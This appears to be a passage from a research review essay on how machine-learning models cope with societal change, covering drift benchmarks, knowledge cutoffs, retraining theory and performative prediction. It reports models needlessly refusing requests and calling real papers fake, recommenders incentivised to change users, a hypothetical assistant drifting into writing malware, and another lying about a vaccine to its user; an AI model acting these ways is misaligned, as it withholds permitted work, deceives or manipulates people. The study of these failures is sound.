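Here R_q(f) is the average error of f when the data follow q. Suppose the lender can choose between model A, which is correct for 95% of salaried applicants and 80% of gig workers, and model B, which is correct for 90% and 86%. With the current mix of 80% salaried applicants and 20% gig workers, A is 92% accurate and B is 89.2% accurate. If Q contains every mix from 80/20 to 50/50, the worst case for both is 50/50, where A is 87.5% accurate and B is 88% accurate. The method picks B, which is 2.8 points less accurate now but half a point more accurate in the worst case. It does not protect against the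 new income law, because Q contains only changes in the mix.

In Wild-Time, no method reliably beat ordinary training, including robust optimization. Yao and colleagues adapted robust optimization to time by treating each run of consecutive years as a group and minimizing the error on the worst group. This raised the score for hospital deaths from 72.9 to 76.9, but lowered accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 43.9% and on paper titles from 45.9% to 39.1%. The worst past years are evidently a poor guide to the future on some tasks. Of the twelve alternatives to ordinary training, each one that did better on some task did worse on another. Even a developer who knew the best method for each task in advance would have recovered only about 3.4 of the 11.5 points.

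In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) review other comparisons of robust methods on data in tables and report similar results, but their own method does better. They trained a model on millions of artificial datasets in which the causal rules shift gradually, so that it learned to recognize a trend and extend it. Across 18 small and medium-sized datasets, its accuracy on later data was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. Eight of those datasets were also artificial, and a method that extends trends presumably helps little when a law changes overnight. Still, the result shows that preparing a model for change in advance can beat ordinary training.

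### Out-of-date models and harder data

A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a model is out of date, because later cases may be harder for any model. In the school portraits, male and female students were easy to separate in the decade up to 1964, but looked more alike in later decades. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two causes by comparing an old model with one trained on the later period. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained on data from time t, the old model keeps a share

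g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

of the accuracy that was achievable at τ.

Around 1970, one portrait model was about 99% accurate on its training period but only 77% accurate on the years that followed. That was about 90% of the achievable accuracy, so an up-to-date model would have scored only about 86% (77/0.90). On these figures, roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from the later portraits being harder and 9 from the model's age. Iovine and colleagues conclude that an apparently persistent failure to cope with change is often delayed adaptation, in which a model falls behind but can still catch up. How quickly it catches up depends on the speed of retraining.

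Their results for satellite images are less reassuring. Models with ordinary training kept only about 75% of the achievable accuracy in later years. The measure can also make an old model look better than it is if the up-to-date one is weak. In this experiment, models trained on a single year's images scored about 32% on that year, while Yao and colleagues' model, trained on fourteen years of images, scored 58%. Some of what Iovine and colleagues attribute to harder data may therefore come from a shortage of new examples. Yao and colleagues also trained models on both periods together, and blamed the shift rather than the difficulty of the data.

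### Decisions whose results come late

For some decisions, the newest complete data are years old, however often developers retrain. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts*, studied how to place asylum seekers in the 35 Dutch labour market regions where they would work the most over their first two years. For placing people who arrived in the summer of 2018, two-year results were available only for those who had arrived before June 2016, and one-year results only for those who had arrived before June 2017.

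The researchers combined the two. Let X be a person's background, Y₁ the share of the first year spent in work, and Y₂ the share of the first two years. For each region, their prediction is

E_recent[ E_old[Y₂ | Y₁, X] | X = x ]

The inner part uses the older data to learn how first-year results relate to results over the first two years. The outer part applies that relationship to the first-year results of more recent arrivals. Suppose, for example, that 30% of earlier arrivals with a certain background found work in their first year. Those who did worked for 50% of the two years on average, and the others for 10%. Using the old data alone, the prediction is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. If half of the recent arrivals with that background found work in their first year, the combined prediction is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

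In the Dutch data, the combined method's squared error was 20–25% smaller than that of either source alone. The researchers then simulated placements based on the predictions, though nobody was actually placed this way. The combined method gave the largest estimated rise in employment from the actual rate of 14.26%, but using only recent one-year results did almost as well.

The method assumes that society changes through many small random shocks that neither build on nor cancel one another. A pandemic can break this assumption. Bansak and colleagues point out that if the most recent year is exceptional and life then returns to normal, older records may describe the present better than newer ones. Helli and colleagues cite work by Ganesan and colleagues on models that predicted deaths in intensive care and failed to adapt to COVID-19 patients, whose illness was unlike that of earlier patients.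 If a hospital had retrained its model mainly on COVID-19 patients, the model could have made poor predictions once those patients became rare.

Bansak and colleagues also tested their method on Tennessee school records, which they scrambled by increasing amounts to simulate stronger shifts. Beyond a certain point, none of the methods learned anything useful. The researchers expect the same result if, for example, a new technology disrupts an economy so much that historical data lose their value.

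### How old a language model's knowledge is

How much a language model loses depends first on where its knowledge actually ends. Pęzik and colleagues compared each model's declared cutoff with the date the model gives when asked and with breaks in the scores of its answers about news. They found the breaks with an algorithm that divides the scores into periods with different averages and penalizes each break so that random variation does not create false ones.

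| Model | Release | Declared cutoff | Cutoff the model gives | Measured breaks | Refusals after last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jul 2025 | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Aug 2025 | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
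| Grok-4 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |

The developer's declared knowledge cutoff matches the measured cutoff for GPT-4o and nearly matches it for Grok-4, but is ten months too late for GPT-OSS-120B. That model's knowledge was already almost two years old when OpenAI released it. Asking a model for its own cutoff is even less reliable than using the declared date.

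The dates can differ because a cutoff marks the newest text in the training data, not how much recent text there is. Developers train models in stages, and Pęzik and colleagues suspect that the double breaks come from a broad first stage followed by selective updates. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who traced some of the gap to web collections that contain many old pages and imperfectly removed duplicates. A break can also appear because developers trained a model to decline questions about recent events, even events covered in its training data, so Pęzik and colleagues counted refusals separately.

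Models also differ in how often they admit that they do not know an answer. The researchers told every model to do this. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 99% of questions after its last break, while GPT-OSS-120B did so for only 32%. GPT-OSS-120B's average score of 0.19 out of 2 means that most of its answers were wrong, so its users are more likely to be misled, although both models lack the same kind of information.

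### Telling a model the date

A developer can easily write today's date in a model's instructions. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested how much effect this has in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They asked models for the current year, and separately had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". Continuing with "was" treats the year as past, while "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. A model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones. In 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, the implied year was on average within ten months of the training cutoff.

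The researchers then gave models one of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. A small model trained to read the year from its instructions stated the target year correctly 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched the target only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. In the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, the best model's verbs matched 53.3% of the targets, and every other model's matched fewer than 40%. Training on text with altered years and editing the weights directly also failed to shift the stated and implied years together.

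In practice, models probably lose less than these figures suggest. Most of the targets were decades from the models' training data, whereas a developer usually needs to move the date by only a year or two. The study also didn't measure whether mismatched verbs lead to worse answers. Adding a date did help models with the Vietnamese addresses, because they had already learned the newer answer.

A model with a wrong sense of time can also reject something true. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 reports by Willison and by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of models that needlessly refused requests because they misjudged their cutoff. Individual reports can't show how common the problem is, but a study of citation checking measured a closely related error.

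### Real papers that models call fake

Scientific conferences have begun to screen papers for invented references, and some of the screening tools use language models. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could tell real references from fabricated ones without looking anything up. The first test used real papers from 2021–2023, and a repeat used real papers from 2024 and 2025. A false alarm is a real paper that a model calls fake.

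| Model | False alarms, 2021–2023 papers | False alarms, 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Large | 25.0% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

The false alarm rates of the first four models rose by 35 to 62 percentage points. These models also caught more of the fabricated references among recent papers, but only because they called nearly everything fake. GPT-5.1 rejected 99.3% of the real papers from 2025.

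Suppose a conference checks 1,000 recent references and 20 are fabricated, about the rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic. At the measured rates, GPT-5.1 would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag about 744 real ones. Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 14 and wrongly flag about 72. Even if a model does as well on newer papers as on older ones, a person would therefore need to check the references it flags.

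Any model will lack information about recent papers, but most of these models treated that gap as evidence of fraud. This failure is different from giving an old answer to a new question.

### Reminders, searches and internal signals

Kim and colleagues reminded four models that their training data had a cutoff and that they could answer "uncertain", with very different results across models. GPT-5.1 no longer raised false alarms on recent papers, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of those papers and for 53% of older ones, which it had previously judged. Qwen3-235B answered "uncertain" for almost all papers, old or new. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much more cautious about recent papers (49% uncertain) while still judging most older ones (9% uncertain), and its false alarms on the recent papers it still judged fell by half.

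The more obvious remedy is to let models look things up. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 consult bibliographic databases up to five times per reference. On the 2021–2023 papers, this raised the share of fabricated references it caught from 84% to 97%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 41% to 48%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call a reference-checking program, its false alarm rate more than tripled, to 43%. The models tended to label a reference fake as soon as one search found nothing, although every database lacks some real papers. This problem is probably worse for recent work, because some databases take weeks or months to add new papers.

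Results were much better when the checking program examined every reference first and a language model investigated only those the program could not settle. With either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 as the language model, this arrangement caught 99% of the fabricated references with fewer than 4% false alarms. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit because they had developed the program alongside the test. The result again concerns the older papers.

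General web search covers far more than these databases, but it helps only if the model detects that its answer may be out of date. Llama 3.1 did not do this when asked about lead in workers' blood. Pęzik and colleagues add that search results may be incomplete.

A model's confidence is little help in choosing what to look up. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,342 facts that change from time to time, such as who leads a government or coaches a team, and marks the ones that had changed since each model's cutoff. On the scale used for hospital deaths, where guessing scores 50, methods that look for doubtful or incorrect answers scored only 49 to 56 at picking out the changed facts. This makes sense because a model can be confident about a president who has since left office, and its answer can once have been right.

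Elbadry and colleagues found a signal of outdated answers in the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. They fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to facts they knew to be current or outdated, then tested it on other facts. It scored 80 to 93 across six models. A model can't contain the result of an election held after its training, so the signal presumably reflects something like how often a post changes hands or how long its last known holder had been there. In a simulation where only 20% of answers could be checked, the method found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for a baseline that relied on how changeable facts are and about 20% expected from checking at random.

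The method could signal when a model should search or ask for help, but at that level of checking it would still miss more than a third of outdated answers. It also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't share. It learned from facts that change regularly, such as who holds a post or owns something, and a new type of law or institution has no such record of change.

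### Whether newer models lose less

Some newer models clearly lose less on citation checking. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is eleven months later than GPT-5.1's, wrongly rejected 57% of the real papers from 2025, while GPT-5.1 rejected 99%. Part of the gain comes from more recent knowledge, which will also become outdated. But a later cutoff alone doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.4 still rejected 28% of the real papers from 2024 and earlier, all of which predate its cutoff.

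Better judgement about unfamiliar papers would be a more lasting improvement. To test for this, Kim and colleagues gave models the titles of 150 real recent papers and asked who wrote them. Claude Opus 4.7 could name the authors for only 29% but accepted 84% of the rest. GPT-5.1 could name none and rejected 92%. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to rely on more than memory, although a model may retain some memory of a paper without being able to name its authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted half of the papers it could not recall and often answered "uncertain" for the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another company, also rejected far fewer recent papers than GPT-5.1. Kim and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because so few models resist the effect.

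The service behind a model's name can also change while the name stays the same. Kim and colleagues ran one test in May 2026 and again in September, with the same instructions and the same 2021–2023 papers, and Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms rose from 7% to 15%. That rise is much larger than the model's change between older and newer papers, so a user who compared a May result with a September one could easily mistake a change in the service for an effect of time.

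Newer models do not always have more recent knowledge at release. Pęzik and colleagues measured GPT-4o's knowledge as about ten months old at its release in 2024, and that of GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released a year later, as about 23 months old. For Anthropic's models, the lag fell slightly, from seven months for Claude 3 Opus to five for Claude Sonnet 4.

The measured losses therefore range from nothing to more than 60 points, and time explains only part of the difference. Two models that remember equally little about the same recent papers can respond very differently, with one accepting most of them and the other rejecting nearly all. The clearest progress among language models has been in how some of them respond to unfamiliar material. There is no comparable evidence of progress across generations of predictive systems such as the hospital models, which must give every patient a score.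 Newer data is still the main defence for developers of these systems.

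## Whether retraining can keep pace with change

A hospital or lender with an out-of-date model can retrain it on newer data. If developers keep doing this, societal change may cause only temporary errors, and robustness would matter much less. That depends on how much harm a system can do before the next retraining, and on how much society changes in the meantime.

### When errors are small enough to correct

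In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it eventually adapts as developers train it on the cases that arise. Because each decision matters little, the adjustment period does little harm. In such situations, developers don't have to foresee the unfamiliar situations that worry Plaut.

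Christiano also states the idea formally. A system makes T decisions in sequence. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, assuming good decisions afterwards, and let k be the latency, the number of decisions that pass before developers can train the system on what happened. The goal is a total result that falls short of an aligned model's by no more than about

ρk√T.

If ρ is 1 unit and k is 100, the shortfall after a million decisions is about 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is about a million units, or 0.01 per decision. The average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero even though the total keeps growing.

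The square root comes from a standard result about learning from a stream of examples. The result applies when the error is a convex function of the weights, roughly a single bowl with no separate valleys. Neural networks do not meet this condition, but Christiano expected them to behave similarly, and the experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with that.

The premise about speed is that ρk, the total damage AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano says this requires that all the AI systems in the world together be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources. He assumes this, without claiming it is true of the real world, to separate the problem of choosing a good training objective from the problem of preventing catastrophes. Lang's argument, by contrast, depends on the world changing faster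 than AI systems can be corrected.

The latency k, counted in decisions, can grow even if developers retrain just as quickly. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a blog post on the same idea, assumes a retraining delay of one to three months. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day and waits 60 days has a k of 60,000. If companies then use it for ten times as many decisions, k becomes 600,000. Although the formula also averages over ten times as many decisions, the shortfall per decision still roughly triples.

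Low stakes also don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. Even there, AI could cause enormous trouble if people could not understand the steps. Retraining corrects only the errors that somebody recognizes, and a gradual loss of human influence might never produce an error that anyone notices.

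### How much recent data a moving world allows

The square-root result compares a system with the best fixed model. If correct answers keep changing, every fixed model may become a poor one, so matching the best of them does not ensure good performance. Learning theorists have therefore asked how small the error on today's cases can be when change never stops. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) reviews three decades of this work and solves a problem it had left open.

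The difficulty is that recent data is scarce and old data is stale. A developer who trains on the r most recent examples gets an error, beyond what the best available model would have, of roughly

√(d/r) + Δr.

Here d measures the complexity of the family of models, that is, how many different patterns it can fit. Δ is the most that any event's probability can change from one example to the next. The first term is the error from having too few examples, which shrinks as r grows, and the second is the error from using outdated examples, which grows with r.

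For d = 100, the trade-off looks like this:

| Drift per example (Δ) | Examples used (r) | Error from scarcity | Error from staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 5,000 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 0.000001 | 29,000 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 0.000008 | 7,300 | 0.117 | 0.058 | 0.175 |

At the slower drift, the best number of examples is about 29,000. In general, the best number is r = (d/4Δ²)^(1/3). When drift is eight times faster, the best r falls to a quarter of its previous value and the error doubles.

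The formula shows how error scales with d and Δ, but it is a bound only up to constants, so 0.088 does not mean that the model will be wrong 8.8% of the time. Peter Bartlett studied learning from slowly changing distributions in 1992, and by 1998 Philip Long had shown that a learner can achieve an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3). In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Retraining every night therefore does not remove this error, because more computing power cannot make up for the shortage of recent examples.

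Drift here is measured per example, not per year, so its effect depends on how quickly new data arrives. A lender with 1,000 new files a day collects 29,000 in about a month. If society began to change eight times faster and the lender also received eight times as many files, Δ, the drift per example, would stay the same and so would the error. Services with millions of users may therefore keep up well on common cases. Keeping up is harder when cases are rare, as with a hospital's patients who have a rare disease, or when outcomes take years to observe, as with the repayment of a five-year loan.

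The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every small change pushes in the same direction. When changes partly cancel, as they do with the seasons, old examples stay useful for longer. The bound is also less informative for large neural networks than for simple models, because d can be so large for these networks that the bound gives no guarantee. In practice, they learn from far fewer examples than it suggests.

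A developer needs to know Δ to use the formula, but it is usually unknown. Mazzetto and Upfal's method works without it. The method starts with the newest example and repeatedly compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r. If every candidate model has about the same average error on both sets, the method doubles r. Once some model's errors differ by more than chance would explain, it stops and keeps the smaller set. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best the bound allows for any r, and the method loses almost no accuracy if the world isn't changing. However, the comparison has to cover every model in the family, which is hard to compute for some families. Mazzetto and Upfal show how to apply the method to binary classification and linear regression.

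These results fit Iovine and colleagues' finding that an old model has often fallen behind temporarily rather than failed for good. They also suggest that a fixed retraining schedule wastes money when little has changed. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) found that retraining only when there were signs of drift cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with continuous retraining, while making the model only modestly worse at telling high-risk cases from low-risk ones. But a trigger can respond only to what it measures, so one that measured only the mix of applicants would have missed the new income law in the lender example.

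### What it costs to update a language model

Training a large language model from scratch every month would be too expensive, and training an existing model further can erase what it learned earlier. Recent experiments suggest that developers can limit this forgetting.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of updates with 114 collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on the first collection and then updated it on each later one. They also trained a new model from scratch about every two years for comparison. The updated model predicted text from the whole period nearly as well as the retrained series, with 2.6 times less computing. This was possible because the researchers made smaller adjustments to the weights as the years went on and mixed a fixed share of older text into every update. Without older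 text, the model forgot a great deal. When every past month got an equal share, the newest month made up only 1% of the hundredth update, and the model learned too little about the present.

The best mixture also depended on the subject. Older text helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a fairly stable programming library, but hurt performance on the programming site Stack Overflow and on PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. This is the same trade-off between scarce and stale data. A general-purpose model covers subjects that change at very different speeds, so no single mixture suits all of them.

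*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) updated six existing models with 1 to 8 billion weights on educational web pages from after their training cutoffs. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and five improved on questions about earlier news. Each model's average score on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original value. The researchers think the models avoided forgetting because much of the new web data repeated old material. Only 30–40% of the addresses in a new collection had never appeared in an earlier one.

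Individual answers changed more than these averages show. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, one model, OLMo2-7B, went from wrong to right on 26.0% and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Guessing explains some of the change in both directions, but a higher average doesn't help a user who relied on an answer the model now gets wrong. Later stages of training can also undo part of an update. When Öncel and colleagues trained two updated models on examples of better and worse replies, one lost part of its gain and the other improved further.

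The largest commercial models may behave differently from these small ones, but the results are some evidence that forgetting will not prevent developers from keeping a model's factual knowledge fairly recent.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Retraining is harder to analyse when the model causes some of the change, because each new version alters the data for the next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its standard mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution that results when people act on that model's predictions. Retraining then means choosing the weights that do best on the data the previous model produced:

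θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes average error on D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it in this way gives back the same weights.

For a simple case, let θ be a bank's predicted default rate, in percent. A higher prediction leads the bank to charge more interest, which causes more defaults, so that the actual rate is

10 + εθ,

where ε is the strength of the feedback. Each time the bank retrains, its new prediction is the rate it last observed. Starting from θ = 0 with ε = 0.5, the predictions go 10, 15, 17.5 and approach 20. There they stop, because a prediction of 20% produces a default rate of 20%. With ε = 1.2 they go 10, 22, 36.4 and keep rising, and the sixth retraining gives 99.3. The bank has followed the data correctly at every step.

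Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles if

ε < γ/β.

In the general case, ε is the most the distribution can move for each unit of change in the weights. The number γ describes how steeply the error curves upwards on either side of the best weights, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the weights or the data change. In the bank's case, with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the feedback must be below 1. The condition cannot be relaxed in general, because for any stronger feedback there are problems where retraining never settles.

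A stable model can still be bad for the people it affects. When the bank predicts a 20% default rate, its predictions are exactly right and monitoring accuracy would reveal no fault, but twice as many borrowers default as when the bank predicted no defaults.

Feedback can also make a prediction false. If a navigation app predicts a traffic jam and every driver avoids the road, there is no jam. After retraining on that result, the app predicts a clear road, sends everyone there and causes a jam. Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar case in which the retrained prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

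Older data can help when the model itself causes the change, although it does harm when the world drifts by itself. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining on data from several earlier rounds settles in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that the delay on a road is 22 − 1.2θ minutes when an app predicts θ. If the app retrains on the latest round alone, it predicts 9, 11.2, 8.6 and 11.7, and the swings keep growing. If it averages the last two rounds, it predicts 9, 11.2, 9.9, 9.4 and 10.5, and eventually settles at 10. A developer who sees a model's performance worsen therefore needs to know whether the model caused the change before deciding whether to use older data.

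Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on 18,357 real credit records, simulating applicants who adjusted three details, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled on a stable model within a few rounds when applicants could adjust only a little, but failed to settle when they could adjust a lot. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's convexity condition, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similar result with conditions on a model's predictions instead of its weights.

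A limitation of the framework is its assumption that a model θ always produces the same data distribution D(θ), whenever people use it. *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem* (Zhang) uses notation in which the next population depends on both the current population and the current model. Society then drifts even while the model stays the same, and a stable point may move before retraining reaches it.

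### Incentives to shift one's own inputs

A model can reduce its error by making people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose it comes up heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true figure by 0.2 points. The stable model predicts 75%, which matches how often the coin then comes up heads. A model that predicts 83% is overconfident, because the true figure is then 77%. Yet its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188), since the coin has become more predictable. Ordinary retraining never finds the second model, because each round treats the coin's bias as fixed.

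A news recommender can score better by predicting clicks more accurately, or by changing its users until their clicks are easy to predict. Designers usually want only the first. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, investigated which training methods find solutions of the second kind. They call an incentive hidden if a learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

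One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the present turn, but lowers the next turn's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained agents to maximise only the present turn's reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. An agent that cooperated would be giving up reward now to improve its future inputs.

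Agents with ordinary training defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better later, so the selection step kept them, even though each learner's own training still gave no weight to later scores. A second test, in which a deliberately bad guess about one number makes another number easier to predict next time, showed the same pattern. Selection was not the only cause, since Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the game in three of five runs without selection.

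Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article increased that user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user remained. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when the recommender was right more than 60% of the time, and less change when it was less accurate than that.

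The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of changing one copy went to a different learner. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

The simulated users were designed to be changeable, so the experiment can't show how much real recommenders change people. It does show that a developer can increase the effect without altering the stated objective. A company that releases several versions of a model and keeps whichever has the best figures after six months makes a similar selection. More frequent updates of this kind could add to the drift they are supposed to correct.

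### Safety tests that expire

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that freezing ensures users get the same model the testers examined. Each update gives them a different one. Updating a model on even harmless-looking data can weaken its safety training, according to work reviewed in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of testing a model's outputs can guarantee that it will stay safe after its weights change.

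Christiano's latency should therefore include testing time. If retraining takes two weeks and safety tests take six, a correction reaches users after eight weeks. Cutting retraining to one day would save less than a quarter of that time. A company could skip the tests and correct errors much sooner, which would lower k, but an untested model might do more harm with a single decision, which would raise ρ.

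Society also changes what a safe model should do. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that developers usually align a model once, to a fixed set of preferences, and that repeating the process is impractical when a new regulation or a newly discovered fault calls for only a small correction. It recommends training on current preferences with a penalty for departing from behaviour that developers have already validated. The penalty helps only if that behaviour is still right, and after a change in the law it could keep the model following the old rule.

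Test results would go out of date much faster under continual learning, in which a model's weights change during use. The Initiative's essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Before release, it refuses to write malicious software. Many users who object to a refusal turn out to have a legitimate purpose, such as testing their own company's security, and the assistant learns that agreeing after an objection makes people happy. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it. After six months, the original test report no longer describes the model accurately.

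Continual learning changes a model's weights, whereas the memory features that chatbots already have store notes or documents outside the model. A developer can delete a harmful note or document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful behavior from the weights.

Regulators could limit how far a model may move from its tested version and require automatic retesting if it exceeds that limit. The essay also suggests keeping logs of what a model has learned, separating the parts that may learn from those that must not, and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. None of these proposals is fully developed. A model that learns from everything it encounters also learns from the tests, so constant testing may make it better at passing them without making it safer.

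### Forecasts of the pace of change

How soon any of this becomes urgent depends partly on when continual learning arrives. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported widely differing predictions from experts. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution within the year, while Karpathy thought the field was three to five major papers away from one. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that existing techniques might be enough if they work at larger scale, and that general human-level AI could then come sooner than people expect.

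Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was much more doubtful. Google researchers had just published a design called Nested Learning, in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Liu thought it probably just made a model forget a little less. Liu said that to learn as people do, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve, and that nobody had demonstrated this. Ali Behrouz, the Nested Learning paper's lead author, also doubted that the design was enough.

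Models may adapt to change without retraining. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer working memory will make them considerably more adaptable over 2026 and 2027 while their weights stay frozen. Safety tests would still apply to the weights, but testers would also have to consider how months of accumulated notes affect a model's behaviour.

Society could change quickly even if continual learning develops slowly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected language models to be transformational even if they stayed at roughly their existing level and never learned continually. If continual learning arrives sooner, a single model that learned on the job could in theory learn every job done on a computer, and Transformer warns that it could greatly speed up changes already visible in the labour market. An article in Lawfare advises policymakers assessing proposals today to account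 for models that keep learning.

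## Whether safe behaviour carries over to new conditions

Developers can retrain a system only after somebody notices that it has gone wrong. Until then, the harm it does depends on how it behaves in conditions its training did not cover. It may become less competent, like the hospital models that grew worse at predicting deaths. It may also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They consider this more dangerous than a loss of competence, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes accidents.

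### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over gaps, avoids enemies and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. In training, the layout varied between levels, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Plaut reports that such an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the wall.

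In the training levels, going to the coin and going to the right earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward which one its designers meant. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

The formal definition depends only on what the agent does. Let τ be the record of an agent's behaviour in new conditions. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that record if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, and let p_dev(τ) be its probability if the agent is a mechanism with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average,

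p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

An agent that crosses every pit on its way to the wrong place meets this condition, but one that jumps aimlessly into pits does not.

A change in proportions alone can cause the failure. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which took one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it helped to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

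*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a hypothetical case closer to social change. An assistant that schedules its user's meetings has learned to arrange them in restaurants. When disease makes restaurants risky, it keeps choosing them, and it lies about how well a vaccine works so that the user will agree.

### How training shapes the goal

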